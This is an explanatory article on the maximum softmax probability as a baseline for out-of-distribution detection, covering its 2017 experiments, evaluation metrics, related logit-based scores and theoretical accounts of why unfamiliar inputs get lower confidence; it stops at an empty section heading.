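# Maximum softmax probability as a baseline for out-of-distribution detection

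## Out-of-distribution detection and the 2017 baseline

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained machine learning model comes from a different distribution from the training data. In image classification, the subject of much of the research, the usual case is a picture that shows none of the classes the model knows, such as a picture of a car given to an animal classifier. The simplest widely used method takes the probability the classifier assigns to its top class, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and treats a low value as a sign that the input is OOD. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this method as a baseline for later ones to beat. The paper first appeared online in October 2016 and then at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in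 2017.

Researchers have since published hundreds of papers on the problem, many presenting detectors that beat MSP by a wide margin in the researchers' own tests. Much of that margin shrank or disappeared when other groups compared the detectors using the same classifiers, test images and tuning rules.

### Why a classifier names a class for anything

For each picture, an image classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

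p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and horse, and computes logits of 4, 1 and 0 for a picture. Softmax exponentiates these to get about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 58.3, to give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A photograph of a teapot goes through the same calculation. Its three probabilities also sum to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the largest, so it must label the teapot "cat", "dog" or "horse". In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) show a network that labelled a photograph of rocks as a baseball for this reason. They note that one can add an "other" class, but nobody can collect training examples of every unknown object.

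Most classifiers rely on a closed-world (or closed-set) assumption that inputs after deployment will come from the same distribution, with the same classes, as the training data. The 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* concludes that a model therefore cannot identify inputs that differ strongly from its training data without some added mechanism. The harm depends on the application. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) mention a food classifier whose users upload selfies, where a wrong label is merely silly, and a self-driving car that meets an object absent from its training data and should hand control back to the driver.

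Cases like the car brought the problem into AI safety early. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on accidents in machine learning systems, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included a section on models that run on a different distribution from the one they were trained on. They wanted a model that often performs well on the new distribution and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. Their examples are more about confidence than error. A medical classifier, for instance, can give a wrong diagnosis with such high probability that nobody flags the case for inspection. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones, often while remaining highly confident. They also worried about safety checks that depend on a trained model, such as a check that a route is clear, because these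 can fail without any outward sign.

Hendrycks and Gimpel cite this agenda twice in their introduction, once on silent failures and once to say that estimating when a model is wrong matters for AI safety. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still treats the two subjects as inherently linked, but criticises earlier work for treating the link only as an informal analogy.

### The score and its threshold

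To use MSP, one runs the classifier as usual and compares the largest probability with a threshold. If the probability is above the threshold, the system accepts the prediction; if it is below, the system flags the input. In the cat example, the MSP is 93.6%, so with a threshold of 80% the system would accept the prediction. MSP is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it works on an already trained classifier without retraining. Several later post-hoc detectors, such as the maximum logit score and the energy score, use the logits directly instead of the softmax probabilities.

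The method does not specify a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) call the threshold case-dependent in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs many detectors under one protocol. Whoever deploys the detector has to weigh missed unfamiliar inputs against false alarms.

Letting a classifier decline to answer is a much older idea than deep learning. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) cites a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition and a 1995 paper by Cordella and colleagues on the reliability of multilayer perceptrons, an early type of neural network. Thresholding softmax probabilities also predates the 2017 baseline. Bendale and Boult used it as a comparison for their own method, OpenMax, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to no known class. The threshold helped somewhat, but they judged it a weak tool because images of unknown classes should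 get low probabilities for every known class, and only a small fraction did.

So the new contributions in 2017 were the tasks, the measurements and the finding that MSP did surprisingly well. That finding conflicts less than it seems with the verdict of 2015. The earlier test included "fooling" images, synthetic pictures that an algorithm had built to get a high score for some class, and a detector that uses only that score is unlikely to detect them. The earlier test also applied a cut-off to the softmax score, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how often an unfamiliar input scores lower than a familiar one. If an unfamiliar image gets a probability of 90%, a cut-off of 80% wrongly accepts it, but it still ranks below the familiar images if they mostly score 99%.

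### What counts as unfamiliar

The literature distinguishes two ways for test data to differ from training data. In semantic shift, the classes change, as when an animal classifier is given a photograph of a car. In covariate shift, the appearance changes but the class stays the same, as in a blurred photograph of a dog. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines covariate shift in the usual way, as a change in the distribution of inputs P(X) while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. In semantic shift, the distribution of labels P(Y) changes, and P(X) necessarily changes too.

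*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as separate axes and illustrates them with driving. A system with no category for bicycles needs a detector of semantic shift. The same system may perform worse at night even when it has a category for every object on the road, and in that case a detector of covariate shift would be useful instead.

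Most image benchmarks test only for semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred image of a dog as in-distribution (ID), since "dog" is one of the classifier's labels and a good classifier should still recognise it. They also offer a demanding formal definition of OOD, having found none in earlier work. A distribution is OOD if, for any share below 100%, such as 99.9%, some region of inputs and labels contains more than that share of it but only a vanishingly small part of the training distribution. Cars and animals satisfy this definition, but many real changes would not, because the old and new data overlap.

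Several neighbouring fields, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition, work on almost the same question as OOD detection. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found that these fields had developed largely in isolation. In practice, open-set recognition differs from OOD detection mostly in how researchers build the test. In open-set recognition, they train on some of a dataset's classes and test on the rest. In OOD detection, they usually keep the training dataset whole and take unfamiliar images from another one. This is convenient, but the two datasets also differ in resolution, framing and colour, and a detector can score well by picking up on those differences.

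This is part of the reason for dividing test sets into near-OOD, which is hard to tell from the training classes, and far-OOD, which is easy. The exact rule varies. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD as semantic shift alone and far-OOD as semantic shift plus an obvious change of style. Version 1.5 sorts the small-image datasets by content. With CIFAR-10 as the training set (ten classes of small colour images, such as airplanes, birds and trucks), other pictures of objects are near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes are far-OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes leave no clear notion of a distant topic, so Zhang and colleagues instead grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD harder on ImageNet almost by construction.

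### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure for a detector because one that never flags anything is nearly always right when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, so the area under it does not depend on any particular threshold. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

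Suppose three ID images have MSPs of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OOD images have MSPs of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40. There are nine pairs of one ID and one OOD image, and a pair is in the right order when the ID image has the higher score.

| | OOD 0.95 | OOD 0.55 | OOD 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID 0.99 | right | right | right |
| ID 0.90 | wrong | right | right |
| ID 0.60 | wrong | right | right |

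The ID image has the higher score in seven of the nine ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the three ID scores were 0.999, 0.990 and 0.960 and the OOD scores were 0.995, 0.950 and 0.940, every prediction would look confident, but the AUROC would still be 78%.

The other common measure is FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. It describes one operating point, and papers differ in which class they treat as positive. The first version of OpenOOD treats ID as positive, as do Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. OpenOOD version 1.5 treats OOD as positive, as do Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) in *Deep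 Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, so FPR95 is the share of ID images the detector wrongly flags when it flags 95% of OOD images.

The six scores above show how much the choice of convention can matter for the same detector. With only three images per class, a true positive rate of at least 95% means getting all three right. To accept every ID image, the threshold has to be just below 0.60, which also accepts the OOD image at 0.95 and gives a false positive rate of 33%. To catch every OOD image, the threshold has to be just above 0.95, which wrongly flags the ID images at 0.90 and 0.60 and gives a false positive rate of 67%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

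A detector can also have a high AUROC but make many errors at a usable threshold. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tested MSP with shrunken scene photographs from the LSUN dataset as the unfamiliar images. AUROC was 95.4%, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 33.6% of the scenes.

### The experiments of 2017

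Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on two tasks. For error detection, which later work calls failure detection, they divided a classifier's predictions on its ordinary test set into correct and incorrect ones and checked whether the correct ones had higher MSPs. This task requires no unfamiliar inputs. For OOD detection, they added inputs from other sources and checked whether the test set inputs had higher MSPs than the added ones. They reported AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve, but not FPR95.

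The classifiers were ordinary for the time. The MNIST classifier, for handwritten digits, was a small fully connected network with three layers of 256 neurons. The classifiers for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, were wide residual networks, a common convolutional design. In error detection, the AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. It fell as the classifiers' error rates rose from 1.7% to 5.0% to 20.7%.

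In the text experiments, a linear classifier judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative, and MSP separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 82%. Small networks sorted newsgroup posts and Reuters stories by subject (AUROC 89% to 91%), and a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, assigned parts of speech to words from the Wall Street Journal (96%). A speech recogniser, also a recurrent network, was trained on the TIMIT corpus of spoken English. It has no figure for error detection because a transcription is seldom simply right or wrong.

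The table gives a selection of the results for OOD detection, along with the mean MSP on the unfamiliar inputs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean MSP on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN, photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST, letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| IMDB reviews | Reviews of consumer products | 62% | 95% |
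| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| Wall Street Journal | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Wall Street Journal | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| TIMIT speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |
| TIMIT speech | Noisy and Chinese speech together | 58% | 97% |

Most of these results are good for a score that the classifier already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest a rough scale, which they call debatable, where anything above 90% is excellent and anything between 60% and 70% is poor. The weblog result is poor on this scale, which they attribute to blogs being closer in style to newswire than tweets are. The same row shows why they printed a chance level beside every precision–recall figure. With newswire as the positive class, the area for the weblogs was 88%, only two points above the 86% expected from random guessing.

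In the later vocabulary, the tests mix semantic and covariate shift. The five held-out newsgroups show semantic shift with little else changed, since all twenty come from the same source, and MSP scored 75% on them. It scored 92% and 95% on held-out Reuters subjects, so new subjects alone do not make the task hard. SUN differs from CIFAR in both classes and style. The noisy speech is pure covariate shift, because English speakers still say English sounds, now with a train or a restaurant in the background. Under the rule that keeps the blurred dog in-distribution, those recordings would not count as OOD at all, yet they produced the best scores in the paper, 98% to 100%. They do come close to a problem raised in the 2016 safety agenda, that of a recogniser meeting noise it never trained on. The noise more than doubled the recogniser's edit distance, the number of corrections its output needs.

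Hendrycks and Gimpel's choice of familiar examples probably inflated MSP's results. In their general description they use only the correctly classified test examples, although in the vision section they write that they use all test examples. The chance levels they report for CIFAR-100 against Gaussian noise, 43% familiar and 57% noise, suggest that they left out the misclassified images, if they used as many noise images as there are test images. This matters for a classifier that gets a fifth of its test set wrong, because its mistakes have low MSPs, with a mean of 66%, and leaving them out removes the familiar images that are hardest to tell from unfamiliar ones.

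### How 91% can be a low score

A digit classifier assigned its top prediction a mean probability of 91% on images of Gaussian noise, yet MSP distinguished the noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

The high probability comes from the exponential in the softmax, so a modest gap between logits is enough to produce it. Suppose one of ten logits is larger than the other nine by g, and those nine are equal. The top probability is then exp(g) / (exp(g) + 9), which is 50% for g = 2.2, 91% for g = 4.5, and 99% for g = 6.8. Training widens the gap on real digits because that lowers the loss. The training data contains no static, so nothing in training keeps the logits for static close together.

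The ranking depends only on how an input's MSP compares with the MSPs of real digits. An AUROC of 90% means that in nine out of ten random pairs of a digit and an out-of-distribution input, the digit had the higher MSP. If typical digits score 99.9%, then 91% is a low score, even though it looks confident in isolation. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence but still carry enough information to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

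A threshold therefore has to be based on the scores of the classifier in use. Flagging every image below an arbitrary cutoff of 80% would have missed much of the static. Thresholds also don't carry over between classifiers. The network that sorted Reuters stories into forty subjects gave stories on unknown subjects a mean MSP of 47% and detected them with an AUROC of 95%, while the part-of-speech tagger gave words in weblogs a mean MSP of 93%.

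### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a second detector, the abnormality module, to show that their baseline could be improved on. They train it in two rounds. In the first, the classifier learns its usual task together with a decoder, an added branch that tries to reconstruct the input from the network's internal features. They then freeze those layers and add new ones on top, which receive information about how much the reconstruction differs from the input. In the second round, the new layers train on clean training data and artificially distorted versions of it, and learn to output a single number for how normal an input is.

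For speech, they trained the module with synthetic white, brown and pink noise, then tested it on recordings with real background noise and on Chinese speech. Average AUROC rose from 80% for MSP to 97% for the module. It rose from 68% to 95% with restaurant noise and from 70% to 98% with car noise. The test distortions were of a different type from the training ones, so the module had learnt something more general than how to detect the three noises it was trained with.

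The 80% baseline depends on the classifier, though. In the earlier speech experiment, MSP alone scored 97% on nearly the same material, but that experiment used a recurrent network. Here the module was added to a fully connected network that labels one short slice of sound at a time. This network mislabeled 29.7% of slices on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech. Because its predictions barely got worse, its softmax probabilities barely changed, which left MSP little signal to use. The module could still detect that the recordings were unusual, and Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that this can be worth knowing even when the classifier still performs well. That is a fair argument, but it changes the goal from estimating the risk of error to detecting novelty. Replacing the classifier also changed MSP's score by about as much as adding the module improved on it.

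On MNIST the module raised the average from 93% to 100%. The training distortions were blur, rotation and Gaussian noise, and one of the five test sets was also Gaussian noise, so at least on that set the gain (88% to 100%) was not on a new kind of input. In both experiments the module also saw examples of abnormal input during training, an advantage that MSP lacks by design.

The MNIST network had the same three layers of 256 neurons as in the first experiment, plus a decoder, but its MSP results changed. They rose from 85% to 87% on notMNIST and from 95% to 98% on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and fell from 90% to 88% on Gaussian noise. Differences of two or three points between detectors in detection papers could easily come from retraining the classifier.

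### Advice to later papers

Hendrycks and Gimpel ended their paper with recommendations for evaluating new detectors. They advised researchers to test on a variety of tasks and architectures, and suggested MNIST, CIFAR, IMDB reviews and tweets as a minimum because results from vision alone might not transfer. They also asked for papers to report the underlying classifier's accuracy along with the detection scores. Because systems change, they wrote, researchers did not need to reuse their exact networks or compare against their published numbers, but should choose their own classifiers, compute MSP from them, and compare the new detector with that. Liang and colleagues recomputed the baseline on their own networks, though they tested only on images.

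The advice to recompute the baseline soon proved sound. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues measured MSP again on wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on a broader collection of unfamiliar images, and the average AUROC was 73%. The original paper had reported 90% for CIFAR-100 on scenes and noise combined. A new detector that scored 85% on the 2018 tests would have beaten MSP by twelve points, but it would have looked worse than MSP to anyone who reused the original figure.

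## Mathematical accounts of softmax confidence and its simple variants

MSP depends only on the differences between a classifier's logits. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 therefore give the same top probability, 93.6%, as logits of 104, 101 and 100. Several well-known alternatives to MSP make small changes to its formula, and they differ mainly in whether they also use the overall size of the logits.

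### Temperature, maximum logit and energy

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax.

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but the top class stays the same. Temperature scaling is popular for calibration, adjusting a classifier's probabilities until they match how often it is right. Liang and colleagues use it for detection in ODIN, a method that also slightly changes the input image before scoring it.

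The maximum logit score drops the softmax entirely.

maximum logit = max(z_1, …, z_K)

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit as a baseline for classifiers with hundreds of classes, and wrote that they claimed no mathematical innovation. The energy score uses all the logits rather than only the largest.

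energy score = log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took the name "energy" from energy-based models, which assign low energy to data like their training data. Their energy is the negative of this expression, and they use the negative of the energy as the detection score, so familiar images score high. They also give a version with temperature T, T · log[exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)], which equals the original expression when T is 1.

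Let z_max be the largest logit. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class shows how these scores relate to MSP.

log MSP = z_max − log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)] = maximum logit − energy score

The logarithm of MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score. Taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the images, so ranking them by MSP is the same as ranking them by this difference. Adding b to every logit raises both the maximum logit and the energy score by b, so the difference doesn't change.

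### Two images that the scores rank differently

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize huskies, malamutes and teapots. Huskies and malamutes are both large sled dogs, and a photograph of a husky gets logits of 9, 9 and 0. An unfamiliar image that doesn't closely resemble any of the three gets logits of 3, 0 and 0.

| Score | Husky (9, 9, 0) | Unfamiliar image (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.50 | 0.91 |
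| Maximum logit | 9 | 3 |
| Energy score | 9.69 | 3.09 |
| Maximum logit minus energy score (log MSP) | −0.69 | −0.09 |

MSP ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar than the husky, while the maximum logit and the energy score rank the husky first. The classifier has strong evidence for a sled dog but can't identify which kind, and MSP doesn't distinguish this from a lack of strong evidence for any class.

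Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MSP is less suitable for large datasets. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are fairly distinct, but many ImageNet classes look alike, so a familiar image can get a low MSP because its exact class is hard to determine. Their results fit this argument, since the maximum logit beat MSP in average AUROC by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 but by about 10 points on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. The problem is worse when one image can have several correct labels, such as a dog on a chair, because the classifier should then give both labels high logits. When they applied a softmax to a multi-label classifier trained on the MS-COCO dataset, AUROC fell by 19.6 points.

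Discarding the size of the logits helps in the opposite case, where an unfamiliar image raises all of them together. For example, a busy texture might activate features shared by every class and get logits of 9, 8 and 8, while a plain but familiar photograph gets 5, 0 and 0. MSP correctly scores the photograph higher, at 0.99 against 0.58 for the texture. The maximum logit (5 against 9) and the energy score (5.01 against 9.55) both rank the texture higher. A similar effect may explain one result in the same paper, where the unfamiliar images were noise with every pixel at one of two extremes. MSP separated them from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 89%, compared with 79% for the maximum logit.

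Temperature can change the ranking too. At T = 10 the husky's MSP is 41.6% and the unfamiliar image's is 40.3%, so the husky now ranks first. At very low temperatures MSP ranks images by the gap between the two largest logits, which is zero for the husky. At very high temperatures it ranks them by the gap between the largest logit and the mean of all the logits, which is 3 for the husky and 2 for the other image. With only two classes, both gaps give the same ranking, and temperature doesn't affect it.

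Rescaling the logits can change the AUROC of MSP, although Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) state in *GEN*, which proposes an entropy-based detector, that it should not. In their own supplementary tests on Swin, a transformer image classifier, MSP's average AUROC was 78.0% at temperature T = 0.2, 87.6% at T = 1 and 88.5% at T = 2. The maximum logit's AUROC stayed at 88.4% throughout, because dividing every image's largest logit by the same T can't reorder the images.

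### The energy score as a density

Liu and colleagues' argument for the energy score is more ambitious than the one about similar classes. An energy-based model turns a score for each input into a probability density by exponentiating the score and dividing by a normalising constant, Z. If we treat an ordinary classifier as such a model, the log density of an image x is as follows.

log p(x) = energy score(x) − log Z

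Z is the same for all images, so the energy score ranks them by how probable they are, which seems to be what a detector should do. Substituting this into the earlier identity shows that log MSP equals the maximum logit minus log p(x), minus a constant, so MSP subtracts the quantity one would like to measure. Familiar images tend to have both a high maximum logit and a high energy score, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between them and unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues therefore call MSP a biased score.

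However, training a classifier doesn't fit this density. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and it stays the same if one adds any number to all of an image's logits, even a different number for each image. Two classifiers could therefore give identical probabilities and have identical losses on every image while implying completely different densities. Liu and colleagues argue that training should still raise the energy score of familiar images, because each step pushes the correct logit up and the others down, and the correct logit comes to dominate the sum. For instance, moving three logits from (0, 0, 0) to (2, −1, −1) raises the energy score from 1.10 to 2.09. This tendency makes a high energy score on training images likely, but it doesn't make the score a density estimate.

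Their real example is also weaker evidence against MSP than it looks. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number, from the SVHN dataset, an MSP of 0.99. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Both scores rank the two images correctly, so the larger gap in energy doesn't affect AUROC. By the identity, the house number's maximum logit is 7.11 + log 0.99, or 7.10. Whenever the classifier is this confident, the energy score and the maximum logit are nearly equal.

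### Why unfamiliar images tend to get lower scores

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99% on the usual image tests. Many papers say that softmax probabilities cannot express uncertainty about unfamiliar images, but if that were strictly true, MSP would do no better than chance. Pearce et al. attribute its success to two side effects of ordinary training.

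Both accounts concern the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of feature activations, h, and each class i has a list of weights, w_i. Ignoring a small constant called the bias, the logit for class i is the dot product of the two lists, which equals ‖w_i‖‖h‖ cos θ_i, where θ_i is the angle between them.

z_i = w_i · h = ‖w_i‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_i

A logit is large when the feature vector h is long and points in the direction of the class. The length ‖h‖ multiplies every logit, so it works like an inverse temperature, and halving it has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling the temperature T.

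One side effect is that the weights spread out. Pearce and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the loss is lowest when the weight vectors all have the same length and point as far away from each other as possible, which for three classes means angles of 120 degrees. The trained networks they measured came close to this, except that the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, were closer together. Spreading the weights evenly leaves the most room between classes, where confidence is low and unfamiliar images can fall. To test whether this matters, they trained small networks on three kinds of handwritten digit and froze the last layer's weights in different arrangements. Accuracy was about 99.5% for all of them, but only the networks with evenly spread or freely trained weights were good at detecting pictures of clothing.

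Even spreading is also relevant to the objection to the energy score. Vectors of equal length spread out in this way sum to zero, so with no bias the logits of any image also sum to zero. Their overall level is therefore not arbitrary, and the maximum logit measures how far the top class is above the average. Shifted to sum to zero, the earlier examples become (3, 3, −6) and (2, −1, −1), and the husky still has the higher maximum logit. In a network like this, MSP at a very high temperature and the maximum logit rank images identically. Real networks only approximate this arrangement, so the size of the logits is plausibly informative but not guaranteed to be.

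The other side effect is filtering. Across its layers, the network learns to keep features that distinguish the training classes and drop the rest. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these features, so ‖h‖ is small, and those it does contain seldom occur in a normal combination, so h doesn't line up well with any class. Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a deliberately simplified formula, assuming that the weights are evenly spread and that all classes except the top one are equally far away.

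MSP ≈ 1 / [1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖h‖ · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ_max))]

Here θ_max is the angle between the features and the top class. With ten classes, features of length 10 that align perfectly with the top class give an MSP of 99.99%. Halving their length lowers the MSP to 96.6%, and then turning them 60 degrees away from the class lowers it to 70.2%.

They also checked the filtering effect by brute force. They trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels, generated over 100 million random patterns, and selected those with the highest confidence. These were noisy but contained recognisable pieces of the digits.

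Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion about the maximum logit. They argue that it works mainly because unfamiliar images lack familiar features, and hardly at all because the network detects new ones. In their classifier, trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about ten features above a fixed level, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

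A second experiment linked the missing features to the objects. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, then blurred only the object in each familiar picture and recorded which features changed. A feature that weakened must have been responding to the object. They then examined pictures of seven kinds of object absent from training. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, weak activation of those object features put the logit 6.2 below its usual value. Features that count against the class, and normally switch off when the object is present, lowered it by another 1.1, and the other object-related features lowered it by about 0.2 in total. Across all 857 unfamiliar pictures, the weakened object features explained nearly all the variation in the score. The blur left outlines intact, so the method may miss some features that respond to shape, but these are unlikely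 to reverse such a large difference.

If the hypothesis is right, an unfamiliar object that shares most of its features with a known class should wrongly score high. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the high confidence that classifiers give to new categories closely resembling known ones. Adding a strange object to an ordinary scene also might not lower the score, as long as the familiar features remain visible.

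Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much each type of failure lowers detection performance. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on each of five small-image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar images. MSP had an average AUROC of 87.7%, and the entropy of all the class probabilities had 88.4%. They then fitted a density model to the features h, which can flag an image with unusual features even if the softmax is confident. This raised AUROC to 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point improvement over entropy mostly to unfamiliar images landing in high-confidence regions away from the training data, and the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same features. The second figure is an upper estimate, because any shortcoming of the density model counts as overlap. Still, no formula applied to the logits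 can fix overlap, since images with the same features have the same logits.

The losses almost vanished in a second experiment with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, where MSP averaged 99.0%. Pre-training may explain only part of this improvement, because the second experiment also used different datasets, including satellite photographs, pets and diseased bean leaves, which look nothing like each other.

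### The proof that confidence rises far from the training data

A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) seems to contradict all this. It covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Most image classifiers of the time used them. According to the theorem, if one multiplies almost any input x by an ever larger number α, the probability the network assigns to some class approaches 100%.

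The proof relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight path outwards eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have the same linear function, one logit eventually exceeds the rest, and the gap grows without limit. For example, if three logits are 2α, α and 0, the top probability is 66.5% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

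Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. With T = 10, the network reaches the same confidence at an α ten times larger. The maximum logit and the energy score have the same problem, because both grow without limit as the largest logit grows. Liu and colleagues cite arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data as a reason to replace MSP, but their energy score has the same fault on these inputs. A network with a softmax output can avoid this fault. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose logits approach zero far from the training examples, give every class nearly equal probability there.

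The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, because a grey pixel at 0.5 can only double before it reaches full brightness at 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. It does apply to data with no natural ceiling, such as some sensor readings or financial amounts. Pearce and colleagues add that the familiar two-dimensional diagrams of overconfident networks are misleading, because multiplying an input is the obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions, while the outliers in image tests are different kinds of picture. They also doubt that a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar.

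The theorem is compatible with the two explanations of MSP's success because it describes what must happen to inputs that no camera produces, while they describe what usually happens to ordinary pictures. Neither the theorem nor the explanations rule out high confidence on a particular set of real images. In the experiments for *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), only some training runs of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier gave highly confident labels to SVHN house numbers. MSP's average AUROC was 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

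### GEN and the smaller probabilities

MSP uses only the largest class probability and ignores how the rest is divided among the other classes. Generalised entropy (GEN) uses many of the class probabilities. If an image's probabilities in descending order are p_(1), p_(2) and so on, its GEN score is as follows.

GEN = −[p_(1)^γ (1 − p_(1))^γ + … + p_(M)^γ (1 − p_(M))^γ]

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and Liu, Lochman and Zach use 0.1. Each term is zero when the probability is 0 or 1, and rises steeply as the probability moves away from either value. The score is therefore highest when the classifier assigns probability 1 to one class and 0 to the others, and small departures from that lower it sharply.

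With γ = 0.1, GEN ranks the husky above the unfamiliar image, at −2.12 against −2.24, even though it uses only the softmax probabilities. The husky's logits give the teapot a probability of only 0.006%. The unfamiliar image's logits give two classes 4.5% each, and the small exponent means that these probabilities have a large effect on the score. Shannon entropy agrees with MSP on this pair. Collision entropy, −log(p_1² + … + p_K²), does too, because squaring makes small probabilities matter even less than in Shannon entropy. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists collision entropy beside GEN as one of the alternatives.

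This sensitivity is a problem when there are a thousand classes. At γ = 0.1, a probability of one in a million still contributes 0.25 to the sum, compared with 0.87 for a probability of one half, so hundreds of tiny and mostly random probabilities could outweigh the larger ones. GEN therefore sums over only the M largest probabilities, with M = 100 for ImageNet.

Liu, Lochman and Zach tested GEN with six ImageNet classifiers and four sets of unfamiliar images, and report an average AUROC gain of at least 3.5 points over other post-hoc detectors. GEN averaged 85.7% and MSP 81.6%. The 3.5-point figure must exclude Shannon entropy, which averaged 83.1% in their full results, only 2.6 points behind GEN. The energy score also slightly beat GEN on one of the six classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT).

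GEN's gain over MSP was much smaller on two further sets of scene photographs, SUN and Places, which the supplement to *GEN* describes as completely unseen. With γ and M fixed in advance, GEN averaged 83.9% and MSP 83.1%. The gain may have fallen from four points to less than one because GEN is less suited to scenes, or because the chosen γ and M suited the first four test sets.

### ATLI and the choice of logits

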